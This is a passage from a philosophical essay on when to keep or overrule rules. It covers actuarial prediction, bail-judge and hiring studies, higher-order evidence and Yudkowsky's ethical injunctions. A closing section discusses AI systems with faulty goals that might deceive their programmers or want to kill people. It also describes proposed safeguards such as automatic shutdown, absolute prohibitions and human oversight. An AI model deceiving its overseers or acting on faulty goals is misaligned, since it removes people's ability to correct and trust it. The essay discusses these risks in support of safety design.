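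Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition, and an example shows why. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will reoffend. Someone who predicts that all 100 will reoffend is right 70 times. Now suppose a clinician predicts that only 70 will reoffend, and picks them using impressions that carry no information. On average, the clinician will be right about 49 of those 70 and 9 of the other 30, or 58 in all. To get more than 70 right, the clinician has to know something about the prisoners that is not in their records.

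### The broken leg

Meehl knew that clinicians sometimes know relevant facts that a rule leaves out. In his best-known example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table.

Overruling a formula whenever it leaves something out can make predictions less accurate. Suppose the table predicts that Glotz will go out every Friday, but he stays at home on 100 Fridays out of a thousand. On two of those 100, he has a broken leg. He also looks tired on another hundred of the thousand Fridays, and stays at home on 30 of them. Someone who always follows the table is right 900 times. Someone who overrules it only for broken legs is right 902 times. Someone who also overrules it for tiredness gains 30 correct predictions but loses 70, and is right 862 times.

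Tiredness triples the chance that Glotz will stay at home, but he is still more likely to go than not. A person who overrules the table for tiredness as well as for broken legs will remember some striking successes and still do worse than the table. A broken leg is a clear enough signal to meet Heiner's condition easily, so a standing rule can safely include an exception for it.

Meehl ended his book by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word", even when a clinician says that this case is different. He proposed checking how often the clinician has been right when saying so. If the clinician's record on those occasions is worse than the actuarial table's, he thought we should ignore the claim, however sincere it is.

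Most of the studies in the meta-analysis could not test what happens when clinicians overrule a formula, because they compared the two without giving clinicians the formula's answer and asking when to depart from it. Meehl reviewed some early evidence of that kind, on counsellors who used an actuarial table. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, records that adding the counsellor's judgement to the table's prediction tended to make it less accurate, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. Counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use the table. Much larger studies have since looked at people who make such choices for a living.

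### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Among workers whose jobs had ended, half had left within 99 days, and new recruits spend their first several weeks in paid training. A hire who stays is therefore worth a good deal to the firm, and length of stay was the study's main measure of quality.

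The firms brought in an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms introduced the test at different places at different times, which let Hoffman and colleagues check that it was useful. Managers who had the test hired people who stayed about 25% longer.

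They then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has chosen the yellow over four unhired greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, the most possible, so this manager's exception rate is 40%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

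A manager with a high exception rate may have learned things at interview that the test missed, or may be biased or mistaken. If managers make exceptions only when they know better, those who make more exceptions should end up with better workers. Hoffman and colleagues found that they ended up with worse ones. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% less time. The test also lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

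The managers' judgement may still have had some value, but whatever they knew was not enough to make up for the lower score. Greens tend to stay longer than yellows, so a manager who made exceptions at random would also have hired people who left sooner.

Hoffman and colleagues also could not see who had received job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellows hired only after the greens turned the job down. The result held when they kept only applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and who got a job there later. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% difference is too uncertain to rely on. These comparisons are imperfect because the passed-over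 applicants who eventually got jobs may have been the best of those passed over. So there is reasonable evidence that managers were wrong to prefer reds, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong to prefer yellows.

Managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers in exchange for shorter stays. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. The people these managers hired produced slightly less, though the difference could easily be chance.

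### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Someone who overrules a recommendation may disagree with it about the facts or about how much risk to accept. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may think the algorithm overestimated the defendant's risk, or may accept its estimate but want to keep fewer people in jail.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges had one narrow legal task, to release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who missed court or were arrested again. For each case, they saw a report with a recommendation to release or detain and risk scores calculated by a formula from facts like age and past convictions. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to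 release and 54% of those to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that differences in leniency would not affect the comparison. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. A judge who ranked defendants by risk the same way the algorithm did would get the same result as the algorithm, no matter how many the judge released.

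But nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. When a judge releases almost everyone, the misconduct rate among those released is close to what it would be if the whole mix were free. Angelova and colleagues plotted all 62 judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often all defendants would offend or fail to appear. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score.

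An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, but another comparison also suggests that the judges did worse than chance. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

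The algorithm was not especially good either. Among the roughly 80% of defendants it recommended releasing, the estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%, less than a percentage point below the rate for all defendants. A rule only slightly better than chance can still do better than most of the experienced people who overrule it, if their exceptions do more harm than good.

These estimates depend on extending a line beyond most of the data. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which addresses the possibility that some judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. In the version published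 in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they again report 90%.

### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. Among defendants with the same underlying risk, the better judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm did.

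These more skilled judges are hard to identify in advance. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, so they did not succeed simply by making fewer exceptions. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the more skilled, and no other characteristic that Angelova and colleagues checked was a statistically significant predictor.

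Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. Compared with the algorithm, this less skilled group raised misconduct by about 3.5 points, while the more skilled group lowered it by about 1.5. Both groups used the facts in the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else they knew.

The clearest evidence comes from a model that Angelova and colleagues trained to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. It shows what would have happened if the judges had always treated those facts in their usual way. The more skilled judges did better than the model of themselves, and generally had a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern. The less skilled judges did worse than their model and would have gained by following their own habits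 more consistently.

The records show some of the less skilled judges' mistakes. These judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were easier on defendants for whom court staff had noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay.

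They also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while out on bail. Such cases are shocking but rare, and the judge is usually not the one who released the person. Over the four shifts after hearing one, the less skilled judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while the more skilled judges showed no detectable change. The next defendant presumably looked more dangerous to the judges who reacted, much as a tired Glotz looks likely to stay at home, but the earlier case carried almost no information about that defendant.

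If this court could identify its skilled judges, it would do best to let only them overrule the algorithm, rather than all judges or none. To identify them, somebody has to keep the kind of record Meehl asked for.

### When following the advice has other rewards

People also follow or overrule advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay emphasises in *Who decides?* (2025), an account of bail research, that judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's prediction of risk was the same. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance,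 a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. These findings show that a person who starts following a rule more closely may have learned nothing about when it is wrong. They do not change the estimate that most judges overrule badly.

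### From other people's rules to one's own

Ann set her own rule, whereas the managers and judges had rules made by other people. This difference may explain part of the harm in the hiring study. A manager who hires a pleasant but unsuitable applicant enjoys working with them, while the firm pays for the turnover. If Ann accepts a bad investment, she loses her own money, so she has more reason to be careful. But caring about the result does not correct an honest mistake about what the evidence shows. The comparison between the less skilled judges and the models of themselves is the finding closest to Ann's case, because the rule those judges would have done better to follow was their own usual practice.

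Exceptions also turn out better in some kinds of work. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the managers they studied were filling simple jobs and did not supervise the people they hired. They cite other research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals saw merits that did not show up in the applicants' CVs and other numerical measures. Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medicine. In one study, most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

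Recht mainly objects to treating such results as a guide to everything. A statistical rule wins when people agree to judge it by its average performance on a few outcomes that someone can record. Many decisions have effects that nobody records, and a person who has to live with a decision may care little about the average. The bail judges are unusual because the law requires them to consider only one kind of outcome. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise usually has several to consider, and may not be able to put numbers on any of them. Rules also go out of date. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, although they stop working well within a few years. Someone who overrules an old rule may have been the first to notice that the world has changed.

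Rare decisions with very high stakes are harder still. Daniel Ellsberg could not have looked up how often leaking secret documents turns out well, so the evidence from bail courts gives little reason to think a formula would have decided better than he did. That evidence does suggest that feeling sure is a weak sign of being right. But someone choosing a rule for such cases has to estimate how rare real exceptions are and how much harm each mistake would do, with no record to check those estimates against.

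Even for common decisions, one person's record may be too short to be much use. The judges in the bail study averaged about 600 cases each, yet Angelova and colleagues found most of the individual estimates too imprecise to say reliably how well a particular judge had done. Ann might get twenty late-night offers in her life. Even with careful notes on all of them, she could not tell whether she was one of the few people who do better by making exceptions. She would have to judge her reliability mainly by how other people usually fare when they decide in the same condition.

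## When reaching a conclusion is evidence that you have gone wrong

Sometimes a conclusion alone shows that the reasoning behind it went wrong. If the treasurer of a village cricket club adds up the accounts and gets nine billion pounds, the total must be wrong, however reliable the treasurer has been in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human rationality, thinks some moral conclusions are like this. *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) gives the example of a person who decides to rob a few banks for the greater good. Robbing a bank might conceivably do more good than harm, but when someone concludes that it would, Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that something has corrupted their judgement than that they are right.

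He therefore recommends a rule against robbing banks that holds even when one's own reasoning favours a robbery. He calls such a rule an ethical injunction, and describes it as a rule against doing something "even when it's the right thing to do". The wording is deliberately paradoxical, and means that you should refrain even when your brain has computed that the act is right. He compares genuine exceptions to winning lottery tickets. They certainly exist, but nobody is justified in buying a ticket, because nobody can tell which one will win. Like Moore, he thinks most apparent exceptions are mistakes, and he adds two separate explanations of why people make them.

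Self-serving bias is one reason that reaching a conclusion can be evidence of error. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the group when their actions mainly benefit themselves. To someone who wants power, it will seem a plain fact that everyone would be better off if they had it. The rule he proposes sounds like nonsense, because it requires people to refuse, for the tribe's sake, to cheat their way into power even if the tribe would gain by it. A different bias would require a different rule. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate how much their self-interested acts harm others. Without a rule to benefit themselves even when doing so seemed to hurt the tribe, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

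The other explanation applies even to people with no bias. Some kinds of act usually turn out well but now and then end in a disaster that the person deciding never considered. Yudkowsky calls these black-swan bets. People had urged him to lie about the Singularity, a predicted runaway advance in technology, because it would win him more supporters. He thought they had no idea of the risks, partly because a liar has to keep protecting the lie from every truth that might expose it. (He thinks deceiving oneself is a worse bet still.)

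Suppose 99 out of every 100 such lies gain 1, and the other loses 500. Each lie then loses about 4 on average. But someone who has told 50 of them has a 61% chance of never having had the large loss, so their record will probably look perfect. If they have never thought of that loss either, they will calculate a gain every time.

Self-serving reasoning and failing to foresee consequences need different remedies. A friend with nothing to gain might notice that a would-be robber is exaggerating the good the money would do. But if someone considering a lie has overlooked a disaster it would cause, a friend who pictures the world the same way will overlook it too. Knowing what happened to other people who told similar lies would help more.

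### Redoing the calculation

Yudkowsky raises the obvious objection himself. Someone who knows about bias and unforeseen disasters can allow for both by redoing the calculation with lower benefits and a margin for the unexpected, and then rob the bank if the robbery still looks best. An ideal reasoner would do this and would not need a rule.

His main reply is that the second calculation uses the same faulty faculty as the first. "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" he asks. Suppose the robber first estimates that the robbery will do a net good of 10. They know that people in their position overestimate, so they try to work out by how much. The correct figure is 15. But their wish for the money, which inflated the first estimate, also makes them think they are unusually honest, so they settle on 4. Their corrected estimate is 6 when it should be −5, and they rob the bank,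 confident that they have allowed for their bias.

Recalculating is less useful the more the second calculation repeats the errors of the first. Suppose 100 people have each concluded that they should rob a bank for charity, and one of them is right. They all recalculate, and the one who is right reaches the same conclusion. If recalculating exposes 95% of the mistakes, about 5 of the other 99 will also still favour robbery, so anyone who does has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. But if the original bias affects the recalculation too, so that it exposes only 10% of the mistakes, about 89 of the 99 will still favour robbery. The chance of being right is then about 1 in 90, hardly better than the original 1 in 100. A check by a sceptical accountant would be more useful than a second attempt by the same person, even if the accountant were no cleverer, because the accountant is less likely to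 share the bias.

So the reply does not show that people can never reason soundly about exceptions. Yudkowsky's own case for injunctions is a calculation that takes the bias into account. But he made it in general terms, with no particular bank in mind, and he warns against waiting until you are really tempted before working out whether you are smarter than your ethics. Ann settles her rule on a quiet Sunday for the same reason.

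Yudkowsky also observes that the people he has seen arguing their way out of an ethical rule always want a more lenient one. He says his own ethics had to become much stricter than the ones he was taught, so if people revised their rules without bias, we would expect some of them to choose stricter rules too. His evidence is anecdotal, and people who decide to be stricter have less reason to argue with him about it. Still, people can test themselves for this bias by looking back over the exceptions they have made and counting how many favoured someone else.

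Yudkowsky nonetheless doubts that any injunction should be absolute: "The universe isn't kind enough for me to trust that." One of his sample injunctions forbids ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you, but he then gives a case that seems to break it. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, to destroy a shipment of heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear research. The ferry's watchman found them, but let them stay when they told him they were escaping from the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that it might endanger the mission, and just shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died, yet Yudkowsky says he can't say a word against what Haukelid did.

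Yudkowsky's missing-information explanation fits this case better than his self-serving bias explanation. Haukelid had nothing obvious to gain from the deaths, so bias is an unlikely reason for his decision, but he may have lacked an important fact. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. If so, the sinking achieved much less than the saboteurs hoped.

### A pilot short of oxygen

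If reaching a conclusion is evidence of a mistake, a rational person should weigh that evidence along with everything else. They might then stop believing the conclusion. In that case, an injunction against acting on it would not forbid anything they still thought best, even though it seems to forbid people to act on what they rationally believe.

Philosophers test this idea on cases in which someone has reasoned well but has good grounds to think otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot called Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps make one answer 99% likely, but she has to do complicated sums to find out which. She concludes that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she checks her altitude and realises that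 she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at this height get the right answer only half the time.

The dials and maps are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on how reliable her reasoning is. It is not evidence of how much fuel is in the tank, and a colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt the answer because of it.

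Whether Aisha should fly on depends a lot on how confident she should now be that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Suppose reaching Hawaii is worth 1, running out of fuel over the Pacific is worth −50, and turning back is worth 0. If she is 99% confident, flying on has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.50, or 0.49, so it looks better than turning back. If she is 50% confident, its expected value is 0.5 − 25, or −24.5. Now suppose she has a standing rule never to head out over the ocean based on a calculation she did at this altitude. Of these two cases, the rule changes her decision only when she is 99% confident, because at 50% she already thinks it best to turn back.

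*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) shows why both answers are tempting. One way to score a person's confidence in a claim is to square its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. At 70% confidence, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, if the claim is true and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is false. The table gives the average penalty for three ways of treating the answer that Aisha's sums produce.

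| Her confidence in her answer | Average penalty if she always reads the evidence correctly | Average penalty if her answer is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Being 99% confident would be by far the most accurate option if Aisha could be sure of reading the evidence correctly, but at this altitude she can't. If she plans to be 99% confident in whatever the evidence supports, she will end up 99% confident in whatever she thinks it supports, and half the time that will be false. She will do better if she plans to be 50% confident, and any compromise, such as 70%, would be less accurate than 50%. Schoenfield proves that this holds for every strictly proper scoring method, a widely used class that includes squared distance. The result also covers milder impairments. If pilots were right 60% of the time, the best plan would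 be to be 60% confident.

Schoenfield describes this as a difference between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but anyone who plans one will probably end up unhappy at home. Beliefs are usually evaluated by how accurate a person would be if they carried out a plan perfectly, which favors 99%. Schoenfield's alternative also counts the likely failures to carry it out, which favors 50%. The disagreement about Aisha is partly over which of these tests a rational belief has to pass.

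### If her confidence should fall

David Christensen and many others think that Aisha should become much less confident. Sliwa and Horowitz defend a precise version of this view in *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015). In their example, Anton, an anaesthetist, is choosing between two doses, A and B. He works through the medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. The hospital chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors in that state pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but neither Anton nor the chef knows that. Sliwa and Horowitz think Anton should now be 60% confident in B.

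Sliwa and Horowitz get this figure from a principle they call Evidential Calibration, which says that you should favour whichever answer your evidence really supports, and that your confidence in it should equal how reliable you would expect your educated guess to be. They include the words "really supports" because of Anna, a colleague who eats the same frittata, sees the same evidence, and wrongly concludes that A is right. A simpler principle would match your confidence in whatever you concluded to your expected reliability, which would make Anna fully rational in being 60% confident in A. They think this is too lenient. On their principle, she too should be 60% confident in B.

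That seems a fair assessment of Anna, but she could not use it as advice. She thinks her evidence supports A, just as Anton thinks his supports B, and neither can tell which of them has made a mistake. They can only lower their confidence in their answers, which makes Anton fully rational and leaves Anna with an error she cannot detect.

If Christensen, Sliwa and Horowitz are right, Aisha's rule and her beliefs agree. The rule is still useful, because hypoxic people feel fine and may not lower their confidence when they should. It can also be based on the altimeter reading, so she doesn't have to judge how clearly she is thinking. The rule doesn't help a pilot who is too confused to read an altimeter, and Schoenfield's result assumes that people can do at least that much.

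The main difficulty is that Aisha has to set aside good evidence. Her dials read the same as before, and they still make it 99% likely that she has enough fuel. It is odd to call someone rational for being much less confident than her evidence supports because of a fact that has nothing to do with fuel. Yet she does seem to have to set the dials aside. Otherwise she could argue that the altitude can't have affected her, since she concluded that she has enough fuel and her evidence shows exactly that. No one would accept this argument from a passenger who had been drinking. The Encyclopedia reports that Christensen accepts both points. He thinks Aisha should lower her confidence, but that doing so breaks a real requirement of rationality, because no response in her situation meets every requirement.

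Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that the problem can't be solved by adding an exception to the rule "believe what your evidence supports" for people with reason to think they are impaired. Someone can then get evidence that they have misapplied the new rule, which calls for another exception, and so on. Ending the regress requires a rule that no amount of self-doubt can overturn. But if such rules are possible, the original rule could have been one, and Aisha could have gone on trusting her dials. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some accounts of how self-doubt undermines belief avoid Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument.

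A related problem arises when a thoughtful friend rejects the principle that you should lower your confidence when thoughtful friends disagree with you. The principle then seems to require you to lower your confidence in it. Some of its defenders make an exception for disagreements about the principle itself. Christensen instead thinks that it can still apply to people who have come to doubt it.

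These objections weaken a general theory of rational belief more than they weaken a rule about flying. Aisha only needs to know when to disregard a calculation, and she can usually tell from the altimeter reading, so her rule doesn't have to survive every possible doubt.

### If her belief can stay rational

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't, and Brian Weatherson takes a similar position. On their view, Aisha has separate evidence about two questions. Her dials support being very confident about the fuel, while her altitude supports thinking that she has probably misread the dials. She may rationally believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence may well not show it. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, by analogy with akrasia in action, which is doing one thing while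 judging that you ought to do another.

Although the combination sounds absurd, a milder version of it seems unavoidable. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Chloe, who is looking at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past. She can't see this precisely, so she should have the most confidence in 20, somewhat less in 19 and 21, and so on. But if the hand is at 19 or 21, she should have less confidence in 20 than she does. Chloe can therefore work out that her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, even though it is exactly right. Many philosophers who think Aisha should lower her confidence accept that Chloe should not. Sliwa and Horowitz also allow some mismatches between a belief and one's opinion of it.

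The more serious difficulty is what Aisha or Anton could go on to infer. Suppose Anton works out the doses for ten patients that afternoon, gets them all right, and remains highly confident of each answer, as Lasonen-Aarnio's view seems to allow. He can then look back over his list and conclude that he got all ten right. A doctor who is right 60% of the time would manage that only about once in 165 attempts, so he decides that the mushrooms can't have affected him. But he has checked each dose only against his own opinion of it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Sliwa and Horowitz argue that a view of rational belief should not permit it. Their own principle avoids it, because Anton would be only 60% confident of each dose and would expect about four of the ten to be wrong.

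Anton's actions are also hard to defend on this view. He could say that he is probably irrational to be so sure of dose B but that B is still the right dose, and then call for the syringe. Aisha could use the same reasoning to fly a plane full of passengers out over the Pacific.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) describes Lasonen-Aarnio's answer to this. Her later work separates whether a belief is justified from whether the person has good dispositions, meaning general tendencies to respond in certain ways. Someone who keeps a belief despite a credible warning shows a tendency to do so whatever the warning says, and most credible warnings are correct. Suppose that 1,000 people receive such warnings and 900 of the warnings are accurate. If keeping a sound conclusion gains 1 point and keeping an unsound one loses 1, people who always keep their conclusions score 100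 − 900 = −800 in total, while people who always give way score 0. Giving way only when the warning was accurate would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that such dispositions "are not normally humanly feasible". A person with one would need to be sensitive to mistakes that they had failed to notice.

So Lasonen-Aarnio can criticise Aisha for flying on, even though her belief about the fuel is rational. But then the rule to turn back really does conflict with Aisha's beliefs. She is rationally 99% confident that she has enough fuel, and at that confidence flying on has the higher expected value. If she should turn back, it is because people who turn back in her situation do better overall, and she can accept this while still rationally believing that she would reach Hawaii.

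Christensen's side seems to have the stronger case about what to do. Setting good evidence aside is awkward, but pilots who do so will run out of fuel less often. Bootstrapping would let people talk themselves out of any warning, and someone with a faulty calculation can do it just as easily as someone with a sound one. Lasonen-Aarnio may still be right about what Aisha's evidence supports. Both sides can agree that she should turn back, and their dispute is over whether she would be acting against a rational belief by doing so.

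The same reasoning applies to the bank case, except that being right half the time doesn't always mean a person should be 50% confident. A sum that is no more reliable than a coin toss gives Aisha no evidence, so she should go back to whatever she would have thought without it. In Schoenfield's version of the case, she starts at 50%, but if 95% of the planes that set out with similar loads had enough fuel, she should be about 95% confident, however muddled her sums. Someone who discounts their own clever argument for a robbery goes back to what they thought before, presumably that robbing banks nearly always does harm. On Christensen's view, then, a person who responds properly to having reached such a conclusion will stop believing it, and an injunction against robbery agrees with what they now think.

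The comparison is limited because Aisha knows how often pilots go wrong at her altitude, while Yudkowsky gives no figure for how often people go wrong when they conclude that they should rob a bank. Someone who already has an argument for robbery may well also have one for why they are the exception.

### Rules written for AI systems

Yudkowsky introduces injunctions with the example of an AI that can rewrite its own code but whose goals are unfinished. If its programmers have made a mistake, the AI may want something they never intended, and may realise that it can get it by deceiving them. He suggests building in a rule that the AI carries out a controlled shutdown if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is right, since that decision would itself be good evidence of a fault. The shutdown must be automatic, because an AI with faulty goals that stopped to consider whether shutting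 down was best would probably decide that it wasn't. Yudkowsky admits that he had not worked out the mathematics for such a rule.

With AI, the danger is bad design. Yudkowsky thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a product of human evolution and would not arise in a machine on its own. He would not ask a society of AIs with well-calibrated judgement to follow the rule that ends don't justify means.

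*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) makes a similar argument for absolute prohibitions, which no amount of expected benefit can outweigh. Suppose an AI called Aidan wants to do something that would kill millions of innocent people. Either this is what Aidan's makers would really want, or Aidan's goals are faulty. Barrington argues that faulty goals are much more likely, so a carefully worded ban should improve Aidan's behaviour.

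The comparison should count only faults that would make Aidan want to kill millions of people. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the makers would want the killing, and one in a hundred that Aidan's goals are faulty. If one in a hundred faults would make Aidan want to kill on that scale, such a fault is 100 times likelier than the makers wanting the killing. Counting every fault would give 10,000 times. Odds of 100 to 1 still favour a ban, but for less extreme acts the same correction could reverse the answer.

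Barrington also considers how a ban on killing should treat risk and how it should be worded. A ban on any risk of killing would prevent an AI from driving to the supermarket, while a ban only on actions certain to kill would allow it to take terrible risks. Barrington proposes multiplying the seriousness of each violation by its probability and rounding small results down to zero, which allows ordinary driving but not a small risk of killing a billion people. The wording matters because an AI forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves. Such a system could be trained as two parts, one that proposes actions and another that can only veto them. This partly answers the worry about recalculating with the same faulty faculty, as long as the two parts don't make the same mistakes.

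In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

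Agolli questions the simpler rule that an AI should withdraw any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. Suppose an AI inspects some software and correctly finds a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but can't point to an error. The AI accepts the warning in its self-assessment. Agolli asks whether the AI should then always drop its finding.

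Agolli returns to the 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate, but now supposes that the AI has an internal signal of how sound its reasoning was. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and in only 45 of the 900 unsound ones. An AI that keeps its conclusion whenever the signal is present gains 95 and loses 45, so it scores 50, compared with 0 if it always gave way. Lasonen-Aarnio thought that people could not normally distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning in this way.

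Now suppose that the self-assessment can't use this signal but has a different clue of its own. In Agolli's example it judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a rule that let it overrule the AI would still do harm. Of the 140 conclusions the AI keeps, the self-assessment rejects 101, and 57 of those are sound. Withdrawing them all would reduce the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right about most of the 1,000 cases because most are easy to reject, but the rule takes effect only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the AI keeps, and in those cases it is wrong more often than right.

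In another of Agolli's cases, the self-assessment is right. An AI auditor decides that a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries in the ledger share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The AI judges this reasoning to be faulty but keeps the conclusion anyway. The disagreement alone does not distinguish this AI from the one that found the security flaw, so it does not show whether the conclusion or the self-assessment is wrong. Training an AI to make the two agree might not help, because it could learn to approve of whatever it had already concluded.

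Agolli's example shows only that such an AI is possible. He notes that no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether a model's reasoning was sound, not merely whether its answer was correct. His argument also does little to justify would-be bank robbers, who have no independent evidence that their confidence is a good signal.

But he finds a better use for self-doubt than automatically withdrawing a conclusion. Among the conclusions that the AI keeps, 44 of the 101 it rejects in its self-assessment are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. The rejected conclusions are therefore the ones worth checking before anyone acts on them. If Aisha has fuel to spare, she can do something similar by writing down her answer, descending into thicker air, and redoing the sum before she heads out over the ocean.

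## When desire or judgement will shift at the moment of choice

Aisha's rule protects her from miscalculating. People also make rules because they expect their desires or judgement to change by the time they have to choose. Tom likes parties but drinks too much at them, so one morning he resolves to stop at two glasses that evening. He knows from experience that after the second glass a third will look very appealing, and that if he drinks it he will probably have a fourth and regret it the next day.

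Tom might still think he should stop, but drink the third glass because he wants it so much. His judgement then still supports his limit, and he only needs help keeping to it. But he might also change his mind at the party. By ten o'clock he may sincerely think that he rarely sees these friends, that he was being priggish that morning, and that another drink would be best for him. The philosopher Richard Holton calls this judgement shift. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* quotes Holton's view that, as a matter of empirical fact, temptation normally works by "corrupting one's judgement".

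Tom is in Ann's position only if his judgement shifts, because only then does his rule forbid what he sincerely thinks best. Even then, it is less clear that he is making a mistake than that she is. Ann's tiredness makes her worse at estimating the value of an investment, which doesn't depend on how she feels. The value of a third glass depends partly on what Tom cares about, and that may have changed too.

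In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat later inclinations against it. He takes weakness of will to be giving up a resolution too readily. Someone who keeps vowing to stop eating meat and keeps giving in is weak-willed, while someone who thinks he ought to stop but has never tried to and never means to is inconsistent but not weak-willed. Keeping a resolution can also be stubborn, as it would be if you resolved to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like and continued despite being desperately thirsty after one. Holton therefore needs some way to tell when it is reasonable to hold firm, as does anyone else who thinks Tom should stop at two.

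### A bargain with a later self

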